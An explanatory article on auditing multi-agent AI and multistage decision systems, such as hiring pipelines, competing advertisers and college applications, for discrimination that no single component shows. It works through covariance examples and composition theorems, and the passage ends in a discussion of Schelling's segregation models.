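# Auditing multi-agent AI systems for discrimination that no single component exhibits

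## What the audit looks for

A fairness audit of an AI system checks whether one group of people, such as women or members of an ethnic minority, gets worse results from the system than another. Auditors usually examine one model at a time, but many decisions depend on several models, rules and people. In hiring, for example, one program may rank the CVs and another score a recorded interview before a recruiter chooses from the remaining candidates. Each of these steps can pass a fairness test while the combination turns away one group far more often than another. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) showed that two fair stages of hiring need not add up to a fair hiring process. *Where Are The Humans?* (Allmendinger, Deck and Mueller, 2026) reviewed 23 studies of fairness in multi-agent AI and found that they often treated fairness superficially and frequently overlooked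 system-level interactions.

Suppose a company screens job applications with two AI agents and interviews only the applicants whom both agents pass. It receives 1,000 applications from group X and 1,000 from group Y. An auditor first runs each agent separately on all 2,000 applications, then runs the two together.

| | Passed from X (of 1,000) | Passed from Y (of 1,000) | Y's rate divided by X's |
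|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A alone | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Agent B alone | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Both agents together | 400 | 150 | 0.375 |

The numbers are invented but consistent with one another. Each agent treats the two groups exactly alike by this count, yet an applicant from X is more than two and a half times as likely to get an interview as an applicant from Y.

### The terms

A component is one model, agent, rule or human step whose output feeds a larger decision. Agents A and B are components, and so is a recruiter who reads the shortlist. The system outcome is the result that matters to the person affected, in this case an interview. The right outcome to audit isn't always obvious. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) calls it the "salient outcome" and uses the example of college admissions. A student may care about getting into at least one college, or perhaps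 only about getting into one with enough financial aid. A student with a 50% chance at each of two colleges that decide independently has a 75% chance of getting into at least one, but an auditor who looked at either college alone would see only the 50%.

"Tested alone" means run on a fixed reference population, without the inputs that other components would pass on. For the hiring agents, that population is all 2,000 applicants. The choice of population can change the result. If the auditor gave agent B only the 1,000 people whom agent A had passed, B would pass 400 of 500 from X (80%) and 150 of 500 from Y (30%), and would look badly biased. Agent A would look just as biased if it were given only the people whom B had passed.

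These tests use different definitions of fairness. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a task get similar probabilities of each result. It depends on a measure of distance between people, from 0 for two who are alike to 1 for two who have nothing relevant in common. The chances of any two people may differ by no more than the distance between them. Two applicants at distance 0.1 can have chances of 0.60 and 0.52, but not 0.60 and 0.40. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, but they listed its availability among the most challenging aspects of their framework.

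Group fairness avoids the need for a distance. It requires that a chosen rate, such as selection or error, be equal or close to equal across groups. Under selection-rate parity, which the literature also knows as demographic or statistical parity, the same share of each group gets the favourable result. Under equal opportunity, a criterion from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the same share of the qualified people in each group gets it:

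Pr(selected | qualified, group X) = Pr(selected | qualified, group Y)

An agent can satisfy selection-rate parity but fail equal opportunity. Suppose groups X and Y each have 1,000 people, 400 of them qualified. An agent that selects 500 people from each group has perfect selection-rate parity. But if it selects 380 of the qualified people in X and only 200 in Y, a qualified person has a 95% chance of selection in X and a 50% chance in Y. Hardt and colleagues objected to parity on this ground, and also because it can rule out a perfect decision. If 400 people in X and 300 in Y are qualified, an agent that makes no mistakes will select at unequal rates. Equal opportunity has a practical drawback too, since the auditor must know who was qualified, and an employer seldom finds that out about the people it rejected. Because the same system can show a gap by one criterion and none by the other,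 an auditor has to choose the criterion before testing.

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rules on automated hiring tools, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. For group Y in the hiring example, it is 15% divided by 40%, or 0.375. The usual US warning level is 0.8, the "four-fifths rule" in the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under the rule, a lower ratio is generally evidence of adverse impact, though a smaller gap can also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers (EEOC, 2024). The ratio can be calculated with or without the guidelines, whose legal standing is uncertain.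 The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unconstitutional, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

Disparate impact is the US legal term for a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification; the EU counterpart is indirect discrimination. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent, unlike disparate treatment, where an employer deliberately treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. The National Law Review notes that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory. A ratio of 0.375 establishes a gap, but whether that gap is unlawful depends on the employer's justification.

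### Three gaps that look the same to the applicant

Someone from group Y who gets no interview cannot tell how the gap arose. The auditor needs to know because different tests find gaps with different causes, and a repair aimed at the wrong cause will leave the gap in place.

Emergent disparity is a gap in the system's outcomes that violates a fairness criterion even though every component meets that criterion when tested alone. The two hiring agents are a pure case, since each would pass even if the auditor required an impact ratio of exactly 1.00. Stricter component tests would therefore not have helped. Under the EEOC guidelines, an employer checks the total selection process first, then examines the individual components if the total shows adverse impact. An employer who did this here would see the overall impact ratio of 0.375, examine each agent separately, and find nothing wrong with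 either.

The audit also looks for compounding, in which each component has a small gap that someone has decided to tolerate, and the small gaps combine into a large one. Suppose a first screening stage passes 600 of 1,000 applicants from group X and 500 of 1,000 from group Y, so the ratio of Y's pass rate to X's is 0.83. A second stage passes 50% of the remaining X applicants and 42% of the remaining Y applicants, a ratio of 0.84, and would show the same rates on the full pool of applicants. Both stages clear the 0.8 threshold, but only 300 applicants from X and 210 from Y pass both, a ratio of 0.70.

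Bower and colleagues worked out when gaps at successive stages multiply under their version of equal opportunity. Both stages must be judged by how they treat people who are qualified for the final job, and the second stage only by how it treats those who passed the first. This is restrictive because, as they point out, a person can be right for the job and still have a poor CV because nobody gave them guidance on writing one, so a first stage that is fair to people with good CVs may be unfair to good workers. Unequal treatment at two stages can also cancel out. In one of their examples, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. If the interview stage selects minority applicants at three times the majority's rate, and the hiring stage selects them at one third of it, the expected hires are 1.8 and 0.2, the same nine-to-one ratio as among the applicants.

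Compounding is not emergent in the strict sense, because the gap was already visible in the component tests, where the two stages had impact ratios of 0.83 and 0.84. A stricter tolerance for each stage would have caught it. Compounding might seem to meet the letter of the definition if the criterion is an impact ratio of at least 0.8, since both stages pass and the combined result fails.

The audit also looks for gaps that one component had all along but nobody measured. For example, an agent might pass 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, but only 100 of the 400 mothers among those women. Its impact ratio by sex is 1.00, but mothers have a 25% chance of passing and the other women 67%. Dwork and Ilvento warn that an employer that checks parity by race and gender may not notice that parents of a particular race and gender fare badly, and that the law may forbid it to ask who is a parent.

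Audit rules allow such gaps. The New York City rules require figures for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, so an audit can comply without reporting figures on age or disability. When calculating the ratios, an auditor may also exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Under the EEOC guidelines, the agencies usually don't expect an employer to evaluate the components if the total selection process shows no adverse impact, so a gap in one component can go unnoticed while another component offsets it.

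Finer categories can reveal disparities that broader ones miss, but each contains fewer people, so a single selection can change the ratio substantially. In the city's example, the ratio is 0.979 for women and 0.85 for Native American or Alaska Native applicants, but 0.789 for women in that second group, which is below the warning level. The 0.789 comes from 7 selections among 17 people, and one more selection would have raised it to about 0.90.

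Strictly speaking, a disparity is emergent only if it is absent from every component, but the literature uses the word more loosely. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had teams of three language models discuss whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how accurate the answers were for men and for women. In the team they present as a case of emerging bias, each model alone already had an accuracy gap of 0.108 to 0.115 (about 11 percentage points), and discussion raised it to 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the format. Discussion therefore amplified a gap that a test of any one model would have revealed. The gaps did not simply multiply as they do in a hiring chain, since another team in the same experiments ended up with a smaller gap than any of its members. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining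 Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, deliberately gave agents a bias through their prompts. When all the agents received it, the bias of the system exceeded the sum of the individual biases, but here too the components were already biased.

An audit has to be able to find emergent, compounded and cancelled gaps, and no single test finds all three. A test of the whole system detects emergent and compounded gaps if the auditor has chosen the right outcome and groups. It can miss a gap in one component that a downstream component cancels, and that gap will come back when the company replaces the downstream component. Component tests locate a compounded gap but cannot detect an emergent one. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system supports neither a finding of fairness nor a finding of unfairness.

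### How components meet

Composition is the way components are joined, and it largely determines what an auditor should count.

In a sequence, each stage receives only the people who passed the previous one. In hiring, for example, an employer first decides whom to interview, then whom to hire. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) proved in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that unfairness can be arbitrarily large even with only two stages.

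Components are alternatives when a person needs approval from only one of them, as when a student applies to several colleges or a family asks several banks for a mortgage. The audit should measure the share of people who got at least one offer.

In competition, components serve different purposes but only one can reach a given person. For example, an employer and a household goods advertiser may both bid for the only advertising slot on a web page that a visitor is viewing. If the household goods advertiser bids more for women, women see fewer job advertisements, even though the employer bids for men and women alike.

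In a discussion, components read one another's opinions and revise their own before the group settles on an answer. Hiring panels do this, as do language-model agents that debate a credit application. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), a study of agents negotiating over an allocation, treats fairness as a property of the negotiation rather than of any one agent and argues for evaluating the system as a whole.

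Mutual adaptation happens over time, as each component responds to what the others have done. Bower and colleagues give the example of mortgages in the United States. Lenders use an applicant's credit score to decide on a loan, and that score depends partly on earlier loan decisions, which lenders also based partly on the score. A test on one day's data will not show how such a loop will develop.

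Real systems mix these arrangements. A graduate may see vacancies through advertisements that had to outbid others (competition), then apply to ten employers (alternatives), each of which screens in two stages (a sequence).

"Multi-agent" covers two arrangements. In the first, a single organisation assembles a team of language-model agents, such as three models that debate each loan application. The organisation owns every part and can run the whole team on test cases as often as it likes. In the second, separate firms' systems act on the same person, often without any contact between the firms. Examples are the two advertisers bidding for one slot and ten banks that each score the same borrower. Each firm can test its own component, but none can run the whole system, and the rejected borrower may be the only one who knows what all ten banks decided.

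## How components that pass alone can fail together

Each agent in the hiring example passed half of each group, yet together they passed 40% of X and 15% of Y. This is possible because a pass rate doesn't show which people passed. Two agents can choose mostly the same applicants in one group and mostly different applicants in another, even when each agent's pass rate is the same for both groups.

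### Screens in sequence

Let a be 1 if agent A passes an applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and let b record agent B's decision in the same way. The applicant gets an interview only if both are 1, so the share of a group that gets interviews is the average of a × b. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus a further term, the covariance:

Pr(pass both) = Pr(pass A) × Pr(pass B) + Cov(a, b)

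The covariance is positive if the people whom A passes tend to be the people whom B passes. It is negative if the agents tend to pass different people, and zero if A's decision gives no clue to B's. When A has the same pass rate in both groups, and B does too, the product of the rates is also the same in both groups. Subtracting one group from the other leaves only the covariances:

Gap in the system outcome = Cov(a, b) in X − Cov(a, b) in Y

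| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| A's pass rate × B's pass rate | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Covariance | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Share that passes both | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The covariances differ by 0.25, which is the whole gap. Testing A and B separately gives an auditor both pass rates but neither covariance.

Two agents can agree more often about applicants from one group than about those from another for ordinary reasons. Suppose agent A favours unbroken careers and agent B favours high scores on a technical test. In group X, the high scorers mostly have unbroken careers, so the agents tend to pass the same people. In group Y, many of the high scorers took some years off work to care for children, so A tends to reject the people whom B would pass. This can happen even if neither agent has data on group membership.

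The combined disparity can be larger when each agent is more selective. If two agents each pass 50% of a group, they may pass the same people or entirely different people, so anywhere from 0% to 50% of the group can pass both. If each agent passes 90% of each group, between 80% and 90% of each group will pass both, which keeps the impact ratio at about 0.89 or higher. If each agent passes five people in six in both groups, the combined ratio cannot fall below 0.8.

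The covariance also explains why agent B passed 80% of X and 30% of Y when it saw only the people whom A had passed. B's pass rate among those people is its pass rate among all applicants plus the covariance divided by A's pass rate, which is 0.50 + 0.15/0.50 = 0.80 for X and 0.50 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.30 for Y. A vendor that tests B on a general pool of applicants will correctly find no disparity, while an employer that checks its own second-stage records will correctly find an impact ratio of 0.375. A test report on a component is therefore hard to interpret unless it states who was tested.

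When each stage's impact ratio is measured on the people who reach that stage, the system's ratio is always the product of the stage ratios. In the example, A's ratio of 1.00 times B's ratio of 0.375 gives the system's 0.375. Small disparities can therefore compound. Three stages with a ratio of 0.85 each all clear the 0.8 threshold, but together they give 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61. To keep a three-stage process at 0.8, each stage needs a ratio of about 0.93. Ratios from tests on the full applicant pool multiply reliably only if the stages' decisions are independent within each group.

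Bower and colleagues proved the corresponding rule for equal opportunity. Suppose the interview stage gives qualified minority applicants 1 + ε times the majority's chance, and the hiring stage gives qualified minority interviewees 1 + δ times the majority's chance. A qualified person's chance of a job is the chance of an interview times the chance of a job after one, so the whole process gives qualified minority applicants (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's chance. The expected result is the same whichever stage applies a correction. In their example with 90 majority and 10 minority applicants, an employer that triples the minority's chances at the interview stage interviews 15 and 5 people, then hires an expected 1.5 and 0.5 if it treats them evenly. An employer that interviews evenly sees 18 and 2 people, and tripling the minority's chances at the hiring stage again gives 1.5 and 0.5.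 However, a later stage can't always make up for an earlier one, because if only one or two minority applicants get an interview, the employer can't hire more than those one or two.

In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) distinguished local fairness, which is fairness at every stage, from global fairness, which is fairness at the final stage. They measured how much precision a selection process loses when it must be fair at every stage. In their experiments, the process could often come close to local fairness with little loss of precision.

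When stages have different purposes, each can also be fair by its own standard while together they produce an outcome that looks unfair. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a university that admits ten students with the same academic record. Two can pay the fees, five need a quarter of the cost and three need all of it. The aid office offers every student a full package with the same probability, say 50%, so admissions and the aid office both treat all ten alike. But the two who can pay will attend anyway, while each of the other eight has only a 50% chance of attending.

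The examples so far assume that a stage judges each person separately. Many later stages compare the remaining candidates with one another, and *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, by Dwork and colleagues, shows that two stages can then produce arbitrarily large unfairness. In a small version of their example, a firm divides 20 equally able applicants into two teams of ten and tosses a coin to decide which team to hire. Its manager promotes everyone if the first team was hired and no one if the second was. Every applicant had the same chance of being hired, and the manager treats all members of a team alike, but promotion depends entirely on the team. In a more realistic version, a company tries to help minority recruits by always putting them in a team with a more experienced majority colleague who can mentor them, but it then promotes the best performer in each team, so the minority recruits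 are seldom promoted.

Testing the whole pipeline would catch both of these cases, but it can miss others. Suppose Alice and Bob differ by 0.1 on the distance measure and each has a 10% chance of being hired. The company always promotes Alice if it hires her and never promotes Bob. Before hiring, their chances of promotion are 10% and 0%, which the measure allows. Once they are hired, the chances are 100% and 0%, a larger gap than the measure allows. Dwork and colleagues suggest that comparing chances before hiring may suit CV screening followed immediately by interviews, while comparing them after hiring matters more when promotion comes much later.

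### Competition for one slot

Two advertisers competing for the same ad slot have different tasks, and each task has its own measure of how similar two people are. Two people may be equally qualified for a job but differ greatly in how likely they are to buy household goods. Dwork and Ilvento require the system to be fair for each task by that task's measure, so two equally qualified people should have the same chance of seeing the job advertisement whatever their shopping habits.

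Their Theorem 1 covers any two tasks whose measures of similarity between people are non-trivial, meaning that each measure rates at least one pair of people as neither identical nor completely different. Whatever rule the platform uses to settle ties, there are two components that are individually fair for their own tasks but violate fairness when they compete.

In the simplest case of the proof, the household-goods advertiser wins whenever both advertisers bid. Let p be the probability that it bids on a person and q the probability that the job advertiser does. The person sees the job advertisement only if the job advertiser bids and the other does not, which has probability q(1 − p). Two equally qualified people must have the same q, but the household-goods advertiser's own measure allows it to give them different values of p. Their chances of seeing the job advertisement then differ by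 q times the difference in p.

Suppose the job advertiser bids on both people with probability 0.6, while the household-goods advertiser bids on the first with probability 0.5 and on the second with 0.1. The first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the second with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Their distance for the job is 0, so any gap is a violation, and this one is 0.24. If the platform settled ties by tossing a coin, the probabilities would be 0.45 and 0.57, which still leaves a gap of 0.12.

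An employer could also use the effect on purpose. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, an employer wants to hire men for a technical role, so it also advertises a job in teamwork management, for which many women qualify, and bids high to show them that ad. Those women then see it in place of the ad for the technical role.

A parity test by sex will usually detect the problem if other advertisers outbid the employer for women in general, a pattern Dwork and Ilvento note in field studies of advertising. The test can miss the problem if they outbid the employer only for mothers, and closing the gap by sex can hide it. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are qualified for a job, 400 of the women are mothers, and a household-goods advertiser outbids the employer for every mother. The employer reaches 500 men and 300 women, half of the men and half of the women who are not mothers. It notices the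 gap and bids more for women until it reaches 500 of the 600 who are not mothers. Half of the men and half of the women now see the advertisement, but no mothers do. Dwork and Ilvento describe this sequence without the numbers. They expect that employment data will rarely include parental status, while other advertisers may target parents legitimately.

In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a hospital advertises cancer screening to older adults and a grocery delivery service advertises to women. Both check for parity by race. When the grocery service wins the advertising slot, women over 50 miss the screening advertisement, but each racial group has the same number of these women, so both advertisers still pass. They proved that advertisers will always pass such a test if the two tasks are unrelated in this way, ties are settled the same way for everyone and each advertiser treats equally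 suitable people alike.

### Alternatives

Dwork and Ilvento call a set of alternatives, such as several colleges, OR-fair if any two people's chances of at least one acceptance differ by no more than the distance between them. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance from n components is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the chance at the first component, and so on. Suppose two students are at distance 0.10 and each of two colleges admits them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, the largest gap allowed. Their chances of at least one place are 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The gap has grown to 0.11, so the pair of colleges is unfair although each college is fair. With two identical colleges, the original gap grows by a factor of 2 minus the sum of the two students' chances, here 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. It therefore grows whenever the two chances add up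 to less than 1. Theorem 2 generalises this: for any non-trivial measure, there is a set of individually fair components that is not OR-fair, even if everyone applies to all of them.

An increase of 0.01 hardly matters, but the gap can grow much more than that. If two people have chances of 0.5 and 0.1 at each component, the gap between their chances of at least one acceptance grows from 0.40 with one application to 0.60 with three. It then shrinks as both people get closer to being certain of an acceptance, but it stays above 0.40 through the eighth application. Dwork and Ilvento expect students to apply to perhaps five or ten colleges, so much of the usual range falls where the gap can be larger than it is with one application.

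Under Lemma 3, adding a fair college to an OR-fair set keeps the set OR-fair if every student has at least a 50% chance of admission to the new college and at least a 50% chance of a place somewhere in the existing set. For example, students with chances of 0.6 and 0.5 at each of two colleges have overall chances of 0.84 and 0.75, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.09. Because even the weakest applicant must have these chances, the lemma doesn't cover selective colleges unless the auditor can group several of them into one block that meets the condition. When applicants must pass every screen in a sequence, the gap can grow even if everyone has at least a 50% chance at each screen. With two independent screens, someone with a 0.9 chance at each passes both with probability 0.81, while someone with a 0.5 chance at each passes both with probability 0.25, so the gap grows from 0.40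 to 0.56.

These calculations also assume that everyone sends the same number of applications. If two equally good students each have a 0.5 probability of admission at any college, the one who can afford a single application fee has a 0.50 chance of a place, and the one who can afford two has a 0.75 chance. The assumption that decisions are independent can also easily fail. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that many structurally distinct models may still misclassify the same person, so an auditor can't infer that ten banks decide independently just because they use ten different models.

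Group fairness again depends on the covariance. The share of a group that gets at least one acceptance is the sum of the two pass rates minus the share that gets both. If the two hiring agents worked for different employers, 60% of X would get at least one interview (0.50 + 0.50 − 0.40), compared with 85% of Y (0.50 + 0.50 − 0.15), so the agents that disadvantaged Y in sequence would favour Y.

Dwork and Ilvento give an example with two identical components. Everyone in one group has a 75% chance of acceptance by each component. In the other group, half of the people are certain of acceptance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies to both components, the first group's chance of being accepted at least once is 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375. In the second group, the people who were already certain of acceptance gain nothing from the second application, while the other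 half's chance rises to 0.75, so the group's average is 0.875.

It is debatable whether this gap is unfair. The chances of any two people in the example have moved closer together, so individual fairness has improved even though group fairness has failed. A college could restore parity by giving everyone the same 75% chance, but it would have to ignore what it knows about the applicants in the mixed group. Dwork and Ilvento think this would sacrifice accuracy "to satisfy a technicality". An auditor who must report group rates would still have to record the gap.

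### A fixed number of places

Employers and colleges usually have a set number of places, so one person's success reduces another's chance, and the order in which people arrive matters. Suppose an employer with one vacancy sees equally good candidates one at a time, accepts each with probability 0.5 and stops at the first acceptance. The first candidate has a 50% chance, the second 25% and the third 12.5%, although the employer uses the same rule for everyone it sees. Dwork and Ilvento note that people with friends at the company hear about vacancies early, so they can apply sooner. They also describe a bank whose software hides applicants' names from loan officers but sorts the applications alphabetically, which puts people with names late in the alphabet at a disadvantage if the money runs out.

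An employer can avoid this if it has all the applications at the start and shuffles them. But Dwork and Ilvento proved that no individually fair method exists if the employer must fill exactly n places and decide on each person on arrival, without knowing how many will come or controlling the order. If only n people apply, it must accept all of them. Since it can't tell whether anyone else is coming, it must accept the first n every time, and the next person has no chance, however similar to the others. *Fair and Optimal Cohort Selection for Linear Utilities* (2021) later studied how to choose exactly k people from a stream under a relaxed version of individual fairness.

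Quotas can also make fairness impossible. Say a college must fill half of a class of 100 with students who can pay full fees. Fifty applicants can pay and 250 can't, and the two groups are equally talented. The college has to admit all 50 who can pay, which leaves 50 places for the other 250, or 20% of them.

Selection-rate parity is easier to achieve, because the employer can take the first men and the first women to arrive, in the right proportions. But if the men arrive from the most to the least qualified and the women in the opposite order, the employer will hire the best men and the weakest women. Dwork and Ilvento warn that the results could then be used to justify hiring fewer women.

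### Unfair parts in a fair whole

A component that fails a fairness test on its own can still be part of a fair system. In *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017) studied systems that send each case to one classifier at random, much as a court assigns cases to judges. In their simplest example, one classifier accepts every woman and no man, and the other does the reverse. Choosing between them by coin toss gives everyone a 50% chance of being accepted.

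Random assignment also preserves some kinds of fairness. If every classifier selects men and women at equal rates, so does the mixture, because a group's overall rate is a weighted average of its rates under the separate classifiers. Equal opportunity is preserved for the same reason. Covariance between the classifiers' decisions doesn't affect these rates, since each person faces only one classifier.

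The guarantee doesn't extend to predictive value, the share of selected people who are qualified. Suppose one classifier would select 100 men and 10 women, and 80% of each group are qualified. Another would select 10 men and 100 women, and 50% of each group are qualified. Each classifier has the same predictive value for men and women. In an even mixture of the two, about 77% of the selected men are qualified but only 53% of the selected women are, because most of the selected men come from the classifier with the higher predictive value.

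Selection rates can also be equal in each period but unequal overall if the mix of applicants changes. Imagine that 90 people from X and 10 from Y apply to an employer in January, and it accepts 80% of each group. In February, 10 people from X and 90 from Y apply, and it accepts 20% of each. Neither month shows a gap, but over the two months the employer has accepted 74% of X and 26% of Y. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that covers fairness in repeated decisions, considers requiring that the groups' rates stay within a threshold at regular intervals. A check at one fixed date isn't enough, since an algorithm can be fair until that date and biased afterwards.

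An auditor who tests a component alone may also raise a false alarm. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a school where football trials come before orchestra auditions and nobody who makes the team can join the orchestra. Suppose a talented footballer has a 50% chance of reaching the audition, while an equally good musician who doesn't play football is certain to reach it. To be fair overall, the orchestra must correct for this, which it could do by giving the footballer an 80% chance of passing the audition and the other student a 40% chance. Each would then have a 40% chance of a place, but the orchestra's rule, tested alone, would look heavily biased towards footballers.

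Teams of language models can show the same pattern. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* paired an agent aligned to an ethical framework with one that was either unaligned or instructed to favour demographic groups over clinical need. Neither agent's own allocation was ethically adequate, but their negotiated allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither would have reached alone.

### How far the theorems reach

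Theorems 1 and 2 prove that failing combinations exist for almost any measure of similarity. They don't show that most combinations fail, or that a particular hiring system does. To gauge how often failures occur, Dwork and Ilvento simulated 100 students whom a university could invite either to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch at the same hour. They drew each student's suitability for the two events independently, built an individually fair classifier for each event, and counted the pairs of students whose chances differed by more than the measure allowed.

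| Who wins if both events want a student | Pairs in violation for pizza | Pairs in violation for the seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Always the seminar | 23.0% | none |
| Always pizza | none | 19.8% |
| A coin toss | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Pizza, with a probability equal to the student's suitability for it | 41.8% | 21.0% |

The violations averaged between 0.03 and 0.07, but the largest in each run often exceeded 0.2, so Dwork and Ilvento doubt that a slightly looser definition of fairness would solve the problem. In this small artificial setting, violations were common, though most pairs of students were unaffected.

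Evidence from recommender systems is more encouraging, although *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) opens with a case where two models that are fair alone produce an unfair ranking together. Recommender systems often rank items by multiplying scores from several models. Here, one model predicts how likely a reader is to click on a book, and the other predicts how highly the reader will rate it. Of two books by non-white authors, one scores 0.1 for clicks and 0.4 for ratings, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.1. Of two books by white authors, one scores 0.2 and 0.3, and the other 0.3 and 0.2. Either model alone ranks the books by non-white authors first and last and those by white authors second and third, which counts as equal exposure. When the scores are multiplied, both books by white authors get 0.06 and rank above both books by non-white authors, which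 get 0.04. Each group averages 0.25 on each model, so the covariance between the two scores again accounts for the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues then proved that fairness carries over from the individual models to the combined score under certain conditions. Taking logarithms turns the product of the scores into a sum, and the average of that sum equals the sum of the averages regardless of covariance. If the log scores and their sums are symmetrically distributed within each group, their medians equal their averages. Equal medians across groups for each model then produce equal medians for the combined score. A statistical test can check the symmetry.

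They also tested how fair a system would become if its designers made each model fair separately. On several datasets, including one from a large working recommender, this made the whole system largely fair, though improving any single model was not enough. Component tests can therefore be worth running even though they don't guarantee that the whole system is fair. It is less clear whether the finding applies to hiring, where a candidate removed for a low score at one stage can't make up for it with a high score later.

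*OxEnsemble* (2025) proves that when several models judge the same case, fairness imposed on each model carries over to the ensemble if the ensemble is "competent" on the relevant groups. Under this condition, combining models never reduces accuracy. Designers can meet it by setting a minimum recall for the models, which is the share of actual positive cases they must find.

No general rule has replaced these special cases. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the way fairness guarantees combine "little-understood" and contrasts it with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a published result. When several analyses use the same data, the total loss of privacy is at most the sum of the separate losses. Unfairness has no such upper limit and can also shrink as components are added. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic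 Fairness* (2026) still cites Dwork and Ilvento's negative result and concludes that analysts have to study bias in the whole system, including its people and procedures.

Dwork and Ilvento call the need for a distance measure the main practical barrier to using individual fairness. Without one, an auditor can't tell whether a gap of 0.11 between two students is a violation. The covariance calculation needs only each person's group and both components' decisions about that person. One employer with two screening agents can produce those records by running both agents on every applicant, but two competing lenders would have to match their records person by person.

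## Segregation that grows from mild individual preferences

Most of the failures described so far can happen when each component decides only once about each person. When components keep responding to one another, a small preference can grow over many rounds into a large separation between groups. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard demonstration in *Models of Segregation* (1969) and *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), using imaginary residents who move when too few of their neighbours are like them. Later researchers replaced the residents with learning agents and language models.

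In all the models that end in separation by group, at least some agents hold a group preference. A test of those agents alone would detect that preference, so the separation isn't emergent in the strict sense. Interaction in these models amplifies and reorganises an existing bias.

### Schelling's residents

Schelling's simplest version has 35 pluses and 35 zeros in random order along a line. Each is content if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side (fewer near the ends), are of its own kind. The discontented take turns from left to right. Without anticipating what the others will do, each inserts itself between two others at the nearest point where half its neighbours will be like it.

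In the 1971 paper, 26 of the 70 are discontented at the start. The first four moves rearrange the left end of the line as follows:

| | First 14 places |
|---|---|
| Start | `0 + 0 0 0 + + 0 + 0 0 + + 0` |
| After move 1 | `0 0 0 0 + + 0 + + 0 0 + + 0` |
| After move 2 | `0 0 0 0 + 0 + + + 0 0 + + 0` |
| After move 3 | `0 0 0 0 0 + + + + 0 0 + + 0` |
| After move 4 | `0 0 0 0 0 0 + + + + 0 + + 0` |

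The plus in second place has only one plus among its five neighbours. It moves past six others and stops at the first point where four of its eight neighbours are pluses. The next two discontented pluses each move past three others to join it. A zero now has four pluses immediately to its left and only two zeros among its eight neighbours, so it moves past the four pluses to join the zeros. The first ten places, which began mixed, now hold six zeros followed by four pluses.

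Each move also changes the neighbourhoods of the agents left behind and of those at the destination. After the first round, eight agents are newly discontented, and after the second everyone is content. The line has become six solid blocks of 6 to 16 agents. On average 81.5% of an agent's neighbours are of its own kind, although each agent required only 50%, and 30 of the 70 have no neighbours of the other kind. A line of alternating pluses and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

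In the better-known version, Schelling scattered 138 agents of two kinds over a grid of 208 squares and left the rest empty. In one run, each agent wanted at least half of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares to be of its own kind, and discontented agents moved to the nearest empty square that met this demand. The average share of like neighbours rose from 53% to about 83% for one kind and from 46% to about 80% for the other. The share of agents with no unlike neighbours rose from about 10% to about 40%. The agents in that run moved in order from the centre outwards. When Schelling started from the same positions but moved agents in order from the top left corner, two-thirds ended up with no unlike neighbours.

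In *Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models*, Cheng, Qu and colleagues (2025) first ran the standard rule with 360 agents on a 20 × 20 grid, then tried language models. The table compares their results with Schelling's.

| Run | Share of like neighbours demanded | Average share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling, line | 50% | 81.5% |
| Schelling, grid | about 33% | below 60% |
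| Schelling, grid | 50% | 80–83% |
| Cheng and colleagues, grid | 37.5% | 77% |
| Cheng and colleagues, grid | 50% | 87% |

Schelling gives three reasons why segregation rises so steeply as agents' demand for neighbors of their own kind increases from about 35% to 50%. A higher demand makes more agents discontented at the start, sends each mover to a place with more of its own kind, and causes more knock-on moves by agents who had been content. But when Cheng and colleagues set the demand very high, agents kept moving and the share of same-kind neighbors ended at 53%, hardly above its starting value of 51%.

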